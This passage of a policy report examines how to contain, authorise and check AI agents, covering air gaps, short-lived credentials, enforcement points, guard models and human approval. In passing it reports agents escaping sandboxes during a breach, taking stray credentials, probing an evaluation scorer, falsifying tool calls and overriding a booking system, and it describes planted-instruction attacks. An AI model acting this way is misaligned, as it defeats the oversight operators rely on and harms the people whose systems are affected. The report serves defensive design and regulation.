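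Physical separation would be far more burdensome. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. He also doubted that the gain would justify the burden for a company such as OpenAI acting alone. A legal duty would address that doubt by placing the same burden on competitors, but companies would still have to station teams at the data centres.

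### The scientists' letter of 13 October

On 13 October 2026, researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell published an open letter on containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. NDTV reported more than 200 signatories on the first day, dpa-AFX reported 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499 by 19 October.

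The signatories make three recommendations, which dpa-AFX quotes:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should adopt high-assurance containment immediately and "initially default to air gapping" those models.
- An international body should standardise alignment and containment methods that allow more access than an air gap does, and should record and track containment failures.
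- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The letter has no legal force, and its first recommendation is too broad as a draft rule. The recommendation covers deployers, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, is on public sale. Read literally, the default would take customers' agents offline until the new body approved something less strict, and that body does not exist yet. Some of the technical work has begun at national level. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a task group in a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with agent monitoring and containment.

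Regulators would also need a test for "cyber-capable". InfoCom describes the target as models that can find and exploit software flaws, but many general-purpose models can do this to some degree. Basing the requirement on the circumstances of a run would be clearer, because an operator knows beforehand whether it has switched off a model's safeguards and whether the task is to attack software. Three of the four best-documented incidents of 2026 met both conditions. For runs like these, an air gap or an offline copy of the web is a reasonable default.

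Yann LeCun did not sign the call, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). His view that the incidents were engineering failures gives little reason to oppose better containment. InfoCom reports that the signatories also see a failure of basic security practice, as well as a problem with the models' behaviour.

The reporting duty is the part that a legislature could adopt soonest. It would cover many of the boundary failures that California's SB 53 leaves out, but it might miss an open connection that no agent used. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices that include a category for such cases, the "near-miss", meaning an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count only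 "uninstructed" actions as control incidents, which excludes an agent that follows an attacker's planted instruction. A containment rule should not copy that exclusion, because the boundary has failed whether the agent acted uninstructed or followed a planted instruction.

### A containment requirement that an auditor can check

A requirement to isolate an agent becomes testable once it specifies what is inside the boundary, what may cross the boundary, who can change it, and how its failure would be detected. The table separates the parts a regulator could prescribe for every operator from those each operator would have to fill in.

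| Part | What a regulator could prescribe | What depends on the system |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | All machines that run the agent's code, all services they can reach, and software that processes the model's output | The inventory of machines and services |
| Permitted destinations | Refusal by default; a written purpose and an expiry date for each entry; separate permission to read and to send | The entries |
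| Changes to the list | A named owner and a second approver; no way for the agent or its credentials to edit the list | The people, and how quickly they must decide |
| Test before each run | Attempts from the agent's own position to reach forbidden outside, internal and neighbouring machines, all of which must fail | The addresses, and the strength of further tests by simulated attackers |
| Alarm | An immediate alert on any connection to an unlisted destination, with a record that the agent cannot alter | The number of refused attempts that should also raise an alert |

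Parts of this are already official advice in the United States. The October practices include strict lists of permitted destinations behind a monitored gateway, a defined security boundary for each agent, and decoys, called "canaries", that reveal when an agent is outside its limits. According to the National Law Review summary, operators should check that the lists and monitors work before restarting after an incident. Checking before every run is stricter but takes little computer time. If each check takes ten seconds, checking before all 141,006 of Anthropic's evaluation runs would take about 390 hours of computer time, spread over many machines.

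No outside auditor could attend that many runs. To keep the test independent, people who did not build the boundary should write it, and an auditor should be able to see every result. The test must also run from inside the agent's environment. A manager at the security firm Forescout says in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that the instructions in these incidents described one set of boundaries "while the technology enforced another". Reading the prompt or the network diagram would only have confirmed what the operator believed.

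OpenAI's experience with its rebuilt package service showed that a simple test has limits. The company's rule about single compromises suggests a harder test, in which a tester would receive full control of one component at a time, first the sandbox, then the package service, then the gateway, and try to reach the internet from it. OpenAI's package service would have failed this test in July. A regulator could require the test for every system that runs with reduced safeguards, but the skill and computing power behind the attack would have to rise with the model's ability. OpenAI now makes large-scale attacks by its own agents part of its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to the statement in ETV Bharat.

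Alarms should distinguish refused connection attempts from completed connections. Ordinary software tries to contact its maker for updates all day, and if each refusal paged an engineer, staff would soon ignore the pages. A completed connection to an unlisted destination should trigger an alert because it should be impossible. The alert should come from a second monitoring point outside the gateway, since an agent that controlled the gateway could silence the gateway's own alerts.

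A gateway can raise an alert quickly because it only has to check a list. OpenAI's August procedure is slower because it requires interpreting an agent's behaviour. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. If staff can't rule out a false alarm in the next 30 minutes, they must pause the activity.

### Deployers and agents that need the internet

A rule written for laboratories would suit many businesses poorly. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, unlike the released models that customers use. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the main control is sandboxing during research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for use by outside customers.

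The five-part requirement is still workable for agents with predictable destinations. The online shop's agent from the first hypothetical case needs to reach only the orders database, the job scheduler and the model developer's address, so its list has three entries. A small shop probably has no network engineer, but its agent software supplier could ship the software with outbound traffic blocked by default, and a regulator could make the supplier responsible for that part of the requirement.

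An agent that compares hotel prices and books a room cannot work this way, because a stored copy of the web would give it old prices and a short list of sites would leave it little to compare. Its operator could let it read widely but send data only to a few approved booking sites. That would limit the harm less than it seems, because a request to read a page also sends information out and can put load on someone else's server. The agent on the Medicare portal was only collecting statistics when it went around the site's refusals. For agents like these, most of the protection has to come from checking individual actions and limiting how quickly the agent can take them.

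Isolation also doesn't prevent harm to systems the agent is allowed to reach. The shop's agent could delete the order database even if the isolation worked perfectly, because the database has to be on its list of permitted destinations.

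## Identity, permissions and credentials for agents

Inside its network boundary, an agent can do whatever its credentials allow. The shop's agent had credentials that allowed it to delete the order database. The standard remedy is least privilege: giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Security engineers have applied this rule to people and ordinary programs for decades, and much of the technology for applying it to agents already exists. Official guidance published in 2026 recommends least privilege for agents, but doesn't say how long a credential may last or how quickly an operator must be able to cancel it.

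### One request through the access chain

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to check the day's supplier invoices against purchase orders. The agent's identity is an entry in a company register, tied to a cryptographic key that no other agent holds. The harness uses this key to prove the agent's identity to an authorisation service, and also sends the clerk's name and the task.

The service compares three sets of rights: those of the clerk (C), those the company allows this kind of agent (A), and those the task requires (T). It grants only what appears in all three:

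G = C ∩ A ∩ T.

It then issues a token, a short piece of signed data that serves as the credential. This token lets the agent read today's invoices and the matching purchase orders on the clerk's behalf until 10:15. The harness attaches the token to each tool call. The invoice system checks the signature, the expiry time and the requested operation, and refuses anything the token does not cover. The security team can revoke the token before 10:15 if something goes wrong.

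Revoking a token is harder than letting it expire, because a tool that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. To reject it sooner, the tool has to check every request with a central service, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends. The tools then depend on that service and have to refuse calls when it is down, because otherwise an outage would remove the check.

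NIST's *Back to the Future*, by two engineers, explains how existing standards cover much of this chain. OAuth 2.0, a common protocol for granting limited access, handles delegation from a person to a program, and SPIFFE gives each piece of software an identity it can prove. DPoP ties a token to a key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The engineers expect these standards to need further development for agents, but think short-lived, tightly limited tokens are possible today.

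### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

If fifty agents use one account, the log shows the same name for all of them, and an investigator cannot tell which one deleted a table. The security team also cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all fifty, so it has a strong reason to hesitate during an incident. OpenAI had this weakness in July, when many of its workloads shared a credential for the package service.

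A person who gives an agent their own password creates a similar problem, because the agent's actions then look like the person's. NIST describes this practice as already common. It is harder to prevent among consumers than inside a company, because a bank or shop may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent. Work on credentials that would link an agent to its user is at an early stage.

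Long-lived keys increase the harm from theft. Suppose a stolen credential has a remaining life L, its owner takes time D to notice the theft, and revoking it takes a further time R. The thief can use it for

min(L, D + R).

If a credential leaks, a one-hour token limits the exposure to an hour even if nobody notices, while the owner of a year-long key depends almost entirely on noticing the leak. When OpenAI's agents read the company's stored secrets in July, almost three hours passed before responders began stopping the runs. A secret that lasted one hour would have expired well before then, although agents still inside the system might have read its replacement.

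The formula holds only if the thief cannot renew the credential. An agent that misuses its own access can keep that access, because its harness will request a new token whenever the old one expires. Revocation therefore has to block renewal as well as the current token.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send requests that cause the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. The agent's identity is genuine and its credentials are valid, so the audit log looks normal and the company takes longer to notice the attack.

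Strong identity does not prevent this, but checking the requester's rights helps in some cases. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent that installs software patches has write access to whole file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Under the formula above, the token would not have included permission to delete the logs, because the insider had no rights over them.

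The same rule might also block the patch, since an ordinary employee may not have the right to install software. Deputies often exist to do things that the requester cannot. In such cases, the company has to define a narrow operation that anyone may request, such as installing an approved patch, without giving the agent a general right to write files.

Checking the requester does not protect against a malicious instruction in a document. If an invoice contains a planted request to change a supplier's bank details, the clerk who started the task may well have permission to change them. The agent should still not have that permission, because it doesn't need it to check invoices. Narrow permissions don't make the agent harder to deceive, but they limit what an attacker can do by deceiving it. A reader commenting on NIST's post correctly objected that permissions control what an agent can access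 but not what it does with that access. Operators therefore also need checks on individual actions.

An agent can also exceed its user's authority without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described how an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had not explicitly approved this. The harm was small, but a request made for one customer should not be able to alter another customer's booking.

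### Delegation to sub-agents

Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. The invoice agent might start one to read scanned documents and another to look up purchase orders. Each should receive a subset of its parent's rights, with an expiry time no later than the parent's. The document reader, for example, needs no access to purchase orders.

The authorisation service has to enforce this, because an agent that can write its own grants can also enlarge them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that operators prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from making unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The record is essential for revocation, because if the security team revokes a parent agent's access without knowing which sub-agents it created, those sub-agents may keep working. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in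 development according to NIST, would carry the limits along the chain so that rights shrink as agents pass them on.

Requiring each sub-agent's permissions to be a subset of its parent's isn't enough to limit quantities. If an agent may approve $10,000 of spending and starts five sub-agents with the same limit, none has more authority than its parent, but together they can approve $50,000. The service has to divide the limit among them or count their spending against a single total.

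Rights can also combine across agents that have no common parent. For example, if one agent can edit supplier records and another approves payments using those records without checking them, an attacker who controls the first can redirect money. This emergent failure doesn't appear when each agent is tested alone, so the company has to examine the combined rights of all agents that rely on one another's output.

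### What an invoice agent could lose

Suppose the company receives 120 invoices a day, averaging $5,000 each, and pays them from an account holding $8 million. To review the invoices, the agent needs to read that day's invoices, the matching purchase orders and the delivery records, and to record a recommendation to pay or query each invoice. It must not be able to add suppliers, change bank details or invoice amounts, release payments, delete records, email outsiders or grant access to others.

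The table compares this narrow set with two broader ones. The sums are illustrative and cover only money paid out wrongly from one day's work.

| Access | What the agent can do | Records exposed | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finance manager's account | Add suppliers, change bank details, release any payment | Everything the manager can read | $8 million, plus any overdraft |
| Its own identity, with approval rights | Approve invoices in the day's batch, without changing amounts or bank details | The day's invoices and related records | $600,000 |
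| Its own identity, with review rights only | Recommend payment or a query | The day's invoices and related records | Nothing by its own authority; $600,000 if a person approves every recommendation unread |

Most of the reduction comes from removing the power to change where money goes and how much is paid. Moving from approval to review removes the rest only if the person who approves the payments examines them. A fraudster could raise the $600,000 by submitting extra invoices, so the company would still want a limit on total spending.

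The table is valid only if the agent can't find other credentials. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. It warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to gain more access. In the 2026 incidents, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic obtained credentials that nobody had meant them to have. An operator therefore has to search the agent's environment for stray keys before relying on a calculation like this one.

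### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The CISA (2026) notice of its release, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is dated 1 May. The guidance is the fullest official account of access control for agents, and its recommendations are specific enough to shape a design:

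- Give each agent a distinct cryptographic identity and list it in a trusted register.
- Compare the register periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed.
- Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and revoke any extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of need.

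The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is much stricter than current practice, since agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to the same document.

The guidance consists of recommendations, creates no penalties, and carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. A legislature or a large customer could make parts of it binding through a statute or a contract, but would have to set the time limits itself, because the guidance gives no maximum lifetime for a credential and no deadline for revoking one. An auditor who found an agent's key valid for a month could call it poor practice but could not cite a limit it had exceeded.

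### NIST's project and the Stop Rogue AI Act

NIST might eventually supply some of the missing detail. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST published the paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke credentials.

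The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November. The project was still at an early stage that month. NIST offered a summary of the comments and invited more on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and had not yet decided whether a demonstration was the best way forward. The page now uses the term "SI agents" for the systems, where SI stands for Super Intelligence. Anything the project produces will be guidance, which companies can ignore unless a law or contract refers to it.

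The Stop Rogue AI Act would create such a link for part of the market. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) proposed it after the Hugging Face breach. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, while *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Gottheimer's office, 2026) dates it to 9 September. The bill directs NIST to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and revoking their access at any time.

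Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations and that NIST would have a year to write them. Josh Gottheimer's office says the bill requires federal contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, whereas Axios describes a push for contractors bidding on new deals to meet the standards. Either version would affect many large software suppliers, which might then offer the same controls to other customers.

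In early December 2026 the Act was still a proposal. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, it will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas of AI policy but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Even if a new version became law in January 2027, NIST's deadline would not arrive until January 2028.

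Gottheimer has since sought stronger measures for the release of powerful AI models. His American AI Security Act, introduced with Lawler on 10 November, would require the government to review these models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would not determine what an agent built on an approved model may do with a company's bank account.

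### What a mandate could fix

A regulator could require a unique identity for every agent inside an organisation without waiting for new standards. An auditor would compare the organisation's register of agents with those actually running, then present a key that isn't on the register to confirm that the tools reject it. Consumer agents would need a later deadline, because the technology for linking them to their users isn't ready.

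Regulators could also set fixed limits on how long credentials last and how long revocation takes. At one tool call every five seconds, an agent makes 720 calls in an hour and 60 in five minutes. A regulator might let credentials last an hour if they only allow an agent to read ordinary records, and five minutes if they allow it to move money or change access rights. To test revocation, the auditor would cancel a running agent's access and measure how long the agent and its sub-agents can still make calls or renew credentials. If an older system accepts only permanent passwords, its operator could keep the password in a separate gateway that issues short-lived tokens to agents, so that no agent holds the password.

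How narrow an agent's access should be is a judgement that depends on the task. Auditors can look for rights that an agent has not used in three months, but it may need some of those for the annual accounts. If its access is too narrow, the agent has to ask a person for the rights it lacks, and NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

A regulator could leave this judgement to the operator but require the operator to record it in a form that others can challenge. For each agent, the operator would list its permissions, the reason for each, and the largest loss they allow, including what other agents could do with its output. If the invoice company listed a possible loss of $8 million for the task of reading invoices, an auditor could question that figure without being an expert in AI.

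## Checking actions before they take effect

An agent with permission to read files and send email can leak a file. Removing either permission would stop it doing its job, so the company using the agent has to check its tool calls before they take effect. This happens at an enforcement point, the part of the software that allows a call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Unlike a simple list of permissions, this check can depend on the call's exact contents and the agent's earlier actions.

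### From a proposed call to a decision

Suppose the invoice company also runs a purchasing agent, which reads files on the department's drive and emails suppliers. Its model outputs a call to email a purchase order. Before running the call, the harness passes it to a separate program that holds the company's rules. The program allows the call if the recipient's address is on the supplier register. If the attachment is the internal version of the order, the program changes the call to attach the supplier version. It blocks the call if the address is unknown, and holds it for a purchasing manager if the supplier is new and awaiting registration.

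*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which the agent asks for a decision but could skip asking, from enforced compliance, in which no call can run without a decision. An auditor can verify only enforced compliance. If the rule program is down, the company must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. The paper holds that stopping is the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the check. A company that depends on its agents would therefore need a spare copy of the program.

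A check covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares eight designs against 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect. Most of the designs place a check somewhere between the harness and the operating system's kernel, and all eight leave at least one route unchecked. Monitoring in the kernel covers almost every action but does not record the content of messages, while a gateway in front of the tools records full content for the few kinds of call that reach it. The paper's software compares the check's records with the kernel's and counts the actions that the check missed. An auditor could use the same method on a company's system, although the paper's test runs covered only four of the 15 routes and the rest of the comparison is based on analysis.

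### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

The company could instead write "never send internal costs to a supplier" in the system prompt. Kaptein and colleagues accept that such instructions make violations less likely, but a prompt cannot block a tool call.

In *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models in six regulated fields under three system prompts. (Their benchmark is unrelated to Osmond and Jego's similarly named survey.) They found cases where a model refused a harmful request in text but still attempted the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the prompt stressed safety. Changing the prompt's wording shifted the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A safety record that depends so heavily on wording is a poor basis for a legal duty, because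 any operator can edit the prompt.

In tests, checks outside the model reduced information leaks for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An operator therefore can't expect the attempts to become less frequent once the checks are in place, and the checks have to work every time.

The paper dates from February 2026 and does not cover later models, so its rates may be out of date. But its central finding has held up in newer models. During the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI's agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but continued it.

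### Rules over a sequence of actions

Kaptein and colleagues describe each policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the path: every step the agent has completed in this task, with its inputs and outputs. The proposed next action is s\*, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done, such as which of them have read restricted data. The function returns the probability that running s\* would violate the policy. Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1.

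The path matters because two permitted actions can be harmful in one order and harmless in the other. Suppose the company labels its files from 0 (public) to 4 (secret). The purchasing agent is allowed to email suppliers. It is also allowed to read rival suppliers' bids, labelled 4, because it has to compare them. A policy scores every action inside the company as 0 and an outgoing email as the highest label among the files the agent has read so far, divided by 4.

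If the agent emails a supplier and then reads the bids, both actions score 0 and the program allows them. If it reads the bids first, reading them scores 0, but the email scores 4/4 = 1 and the program blocks it. A rule applied to each action separately would have to allow both sequences or ban one of the actions altogether.

This policy is crude, since the blocked email might only have confirmed a delivery date. The company could avoid the problem by using one agent to compare bids and another to write to suppliers. It would then need the shared record Σ, because the first agent might pass a rival's price to the second. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bank's advisory agent and trading agent each follow their own rules but together breach an information barrier.

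Where several policies apply, they combine the scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

The program then compares v with thresholds the organisation has chosen. The formula treats the policies as independent, although many of them will react to the same feature of a call. Fifty policies that each return 0.02 give a combined score of 0.64, which could block an action that no policy would block on its own. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations.

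Their paper reports no experiments, and its example is a product from Kyvvu, where Kaptein and Khan work. They expect most useful policies to be plain yes-or-no rules, such as "no external email after reading a secret file", which need no probabilities. The rules must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the records can rerun a decision and get the same answer.

The framework assumes that agents do not plan ways around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues called this assumption reasonable but fragile in March 2026. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were running experiments to learn how the scorer in their evaluation worked, so a regulator should not rely on the assumption.

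### When the right answer depends on the equipment

The safety of some calls depends on facts that aren't in the agent's history. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studied typed commands to industrial machines. The command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear, but dangerous when something is blocking the beam.

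A checker that receives only the text cannot tell the two cases apart, so it answers "allow" with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q in the clear case and 1 − q in the blocked case. On average, it gets q + (1 − q) = 1 of the two cases right, however capable it is.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four language models on 15 such pairs and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both cases right. No model could reliably tell the two cases apart when given only the command, or the command and the safety rules. When they also received the machine's current state, Mistral Small 24B solved 13 pairs, Qwen 2.5 14B solved 11, Mistral 7B solved four and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. A short program that applied the rules solved all 15, but this only confirms that the inputs were sufficient, because the same rules had defined the correct answers.

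Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this failure. A model that denied every command scored 66% on the full set of 50 cases, even though it did not distinguish between the two cases in any pair.

The models were small and the authors wrote most of the rules, so these scores are weak evidence of how frontier models would perform. A frontier model would probably score higher when given the machine's state, but it would score no higher without the state because it would lack the necessary information.

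The same is true of office software. When the online shop's agent proposed to delete a table that looked like old test data, the text of the call did not show whether the table was in use. A state-dependent rule could allow deletion only if a tested backup exists and no program has written to the table for 30 days. That rule would have blocked the deletion, because the table held live orders and had been written to within the past 30 days.

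The check must read these facts from the database, because the model's account of them may be wrong. They can also change between the check and the deletion, so the program should lock the table before checking them. For machinery, Taukoor and colleagues advise keeping the controller's own safety interlocks as well.

### Asking a second model

No fixed rule can decide whether the wording of an email gives away a rival's price. For cases like this, some developers use a guard model, a second AI model that classifies each proposed tool call. One design, in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), gives the guard the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full call and a description of the tool. The design withholds the agent's reasoning from the guard and blocks the call if the check returns an error or times out.

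For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy of the models without special training, at 57.5%. According to the paper's summary, frontier models also caught fewer than 60% of high-risk actions, although a few results on individual test sets were higher. Training a small Qwen model on the labels raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It caught only 67% of high-risk actions on kinds of website absent from its training. Zheng and colleagues consider catching even 95% of risky actions unacceptable where money or legal commitments are involved, because one in 20 would still get through.

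In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard and used it to protect working agents. The table shows their results for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

| Protection | Planted attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, ending the run when it detects an attack | 1.0% | 20.8% |
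| TS-Guard, returning feedback so that the agent can continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback protected almost as well as ending the run, and the agent completed twice as many tasks. With a Qwen2.5-14B agent, successful attacks fell from 17.6% to 1.8% and task completion barely changed.

In another test, the Qwen agent resisted attacks better when it received the guard's full analysis (7% succeeded) than when it received only the safety rating (26% succeeded). *StepGuard* (2026), a later design, hides the guard's reasoning from the agent. This may be wiser if the agent searches for gaps in its controls, because it would learn something about the guard from each explanation. Mou and colleagues did not test such an agent.

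False alarms are the larger practical problem. The published AgentDojo figures imply that TS-Guard flagged 64 of 868 safe calls, or about 7%, and that GPT-4o, used as a guard, flagged about 62%. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, TS-Guard's rate would produce more than 700 false alarms for each harmful call. The rate may be lower in ordinary work, because these test runs contained planted attacks. But *StepGuard* reports that its newer guard can also give too much weight to suspicious context, even when the agent is handling it safely.

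GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models in *WebGuard* and *ToolSafe* are several generations old, so these figures no longer describe the best guards available. *StepGuard* used a more recent agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B. The most relevant evidence for frontier models is still OpenAI's own test of its automatic reviewer. The results were encouraging but preliminary, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

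*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guards mostly check for forbidden actions, so they miss actions that an agent should take but doesn't. Better models may not close this gap. A rule covering the sequence of actions can require a backup before a database migration, but if the agent stops halfway through the migration, there is no further call to check. The operator needs a separate alarm for unfinished work.

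Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes automatic checks for requirements where the necessary facts are available before the action, the rule is definite, and the harm is hard to undo. A rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders meets these criteria, but a duty to rank suppliers fairly does not. A regulator could require fixed or state-dependent rules for actions that meet the criteria. Guard models are useful as an extra check, but their measured error rates are too high for them to be the only check.

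### The case for three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can be enough. Its example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. A user layer compares the plan with the request and the home's policies, and rejects a visit during rest hours. An operational layer checks current conditions and blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer limits the force of the robot's arm as it moves. Each later layer depends on information that did not exist when the previous one made its decision.

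Each layer also has a contract: if certain assumptions hold, it keeps its guarantee with a stated probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

Three layers that each succeed 99% of the time keep the system safe at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are related. Weakening any layer reduces overall safety, and strengthening another does not compensate, because each layer guards against something different.

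Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can yet measure these probabilities properly. Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, but standard statistical methods assume independent samples. The measurements must be repeated whenever the model is replaced, and conditions can drift from those under which they were made. Running three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control. The design covers only one agent, so it cannot establish whether a message from another agent carries a person's authority.

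If one language model runs several layers, they may also fail together. If they do, the 97% figure is too low, because every run needs all three layers to work and simultaneous failures spoil fewer runs than separate ones. Shared failures are dangerous when an operator treats the layers as backups for one another, because a common cause would disable a layer and its backup at once.

"Structurally required" is too strong for office agents. A purchasing agent has no moving arm, and the paper accepts that a single component could be enough if it reproduced the three stages internally. But the argument about timing is sound. A company that approves an agent's plan at nine o'clock still has to check the payment at noon, because the bank details may have changed.

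### Approving what nobody can undo

Some actions need a person's approval because a mistake would be permanent. *WebGuard* classifies actions as high-risk if they have significant or irreversible consequences, such as deleting an account or sending an email. This category is too broad for an approval rule because the purchasing agent would need permission for every message.

A rule could instead call an action irreversible if the operator cannot restore the previous state within a set time, using means that the agent does not control. To prove that an action is reversible, the operator would have to perform it on a copy and undo it. The time limit matters because some actions can be undone only for a limited period. In the shop's case, staff could have recovered the deleted orders until the nightly backup replaced the last good copy.

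The rule also needs a threshold of harm, because sending an email is irreversible but usually harmless. Koch's example requires approval for purchases above EUR 5,000, an illustrative figure. An agent could stay below that limit by splitting a purchase, so the check has to add up related purchases, as a spending cap would.

Reviewers need enough information to disagree with the agent. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a system that gives the agent several chances to correct a faulty call and then sends a person the complete history of the run, with all the feedback so far. After thousands of steps, few people would read it. A reviewer would be better served by one screen showing:

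- the exact call, including the amount and the recipient;
- what it will change, and whether anyone can reverse it;
- the rule that stopped it;
- the source of the important facts, such as an emailed document that supplied new bank details.

The enforcement point should supply this information from its own records. METR found falsified tool calls in some of OpenAI's transcripts, so the agent's own account isn't a safe basis for approval. Approval should cover only the call displayed and lapse if any detail changes. Koch would also record the requester's identity and the time, and keep an approval log that nobody can alter.

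There is little evidence on inattentive approval. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a reviewer with too much context to read and too little time may become a "rubber stamp", but they give no measurements. NIST has made a similar warning. The open-source maintainer who resisted AISI's agent in July did pay attention, but they were looking after their own project, which is a different job from working through a queue of approval requests.

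Sending every flagged action to a person can overwhelm the reviewer. Suppose an agent makes 720 calls an hour and a guard wrongly flags 7% of them. The reviewer gets about 50 unnecessary requests an hour. With ten agents, one arrives roughly every seven seconds, which is too little time to examine a payment. Operators should therefore reserve human approval for a short list of irreversible actions and let the software block or correct other flagged actions.

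An auditor could measure reviewers' attention directly by placing fake harmful calls in the queue and counting how many they approve. The calls would be disabled so that approving them does nothing. A regulator could require this test now, along with a limit on requests per reviewer, but it would have little basis for choosing a pass mark until operators had collected some results.

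## Limits on rate, spending and spread across many agents

Ten thousand agents can bring down a payment network even if an enforcement point correctly allows each of their calls. In the hypothetical case of the retried invoices, the harm came from the combined rate of 20,000 attempts a minute. Preventing this kind of failure requires limits on what a group of agents does together and on how far one agent's failure can spread to others.

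### How groups of agents fail

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* catalogues ways that groups of agents can fail and the controls that might address each one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government's industry department. The report, dated 10 August 2026, does not prescribe any control and is not government policy.

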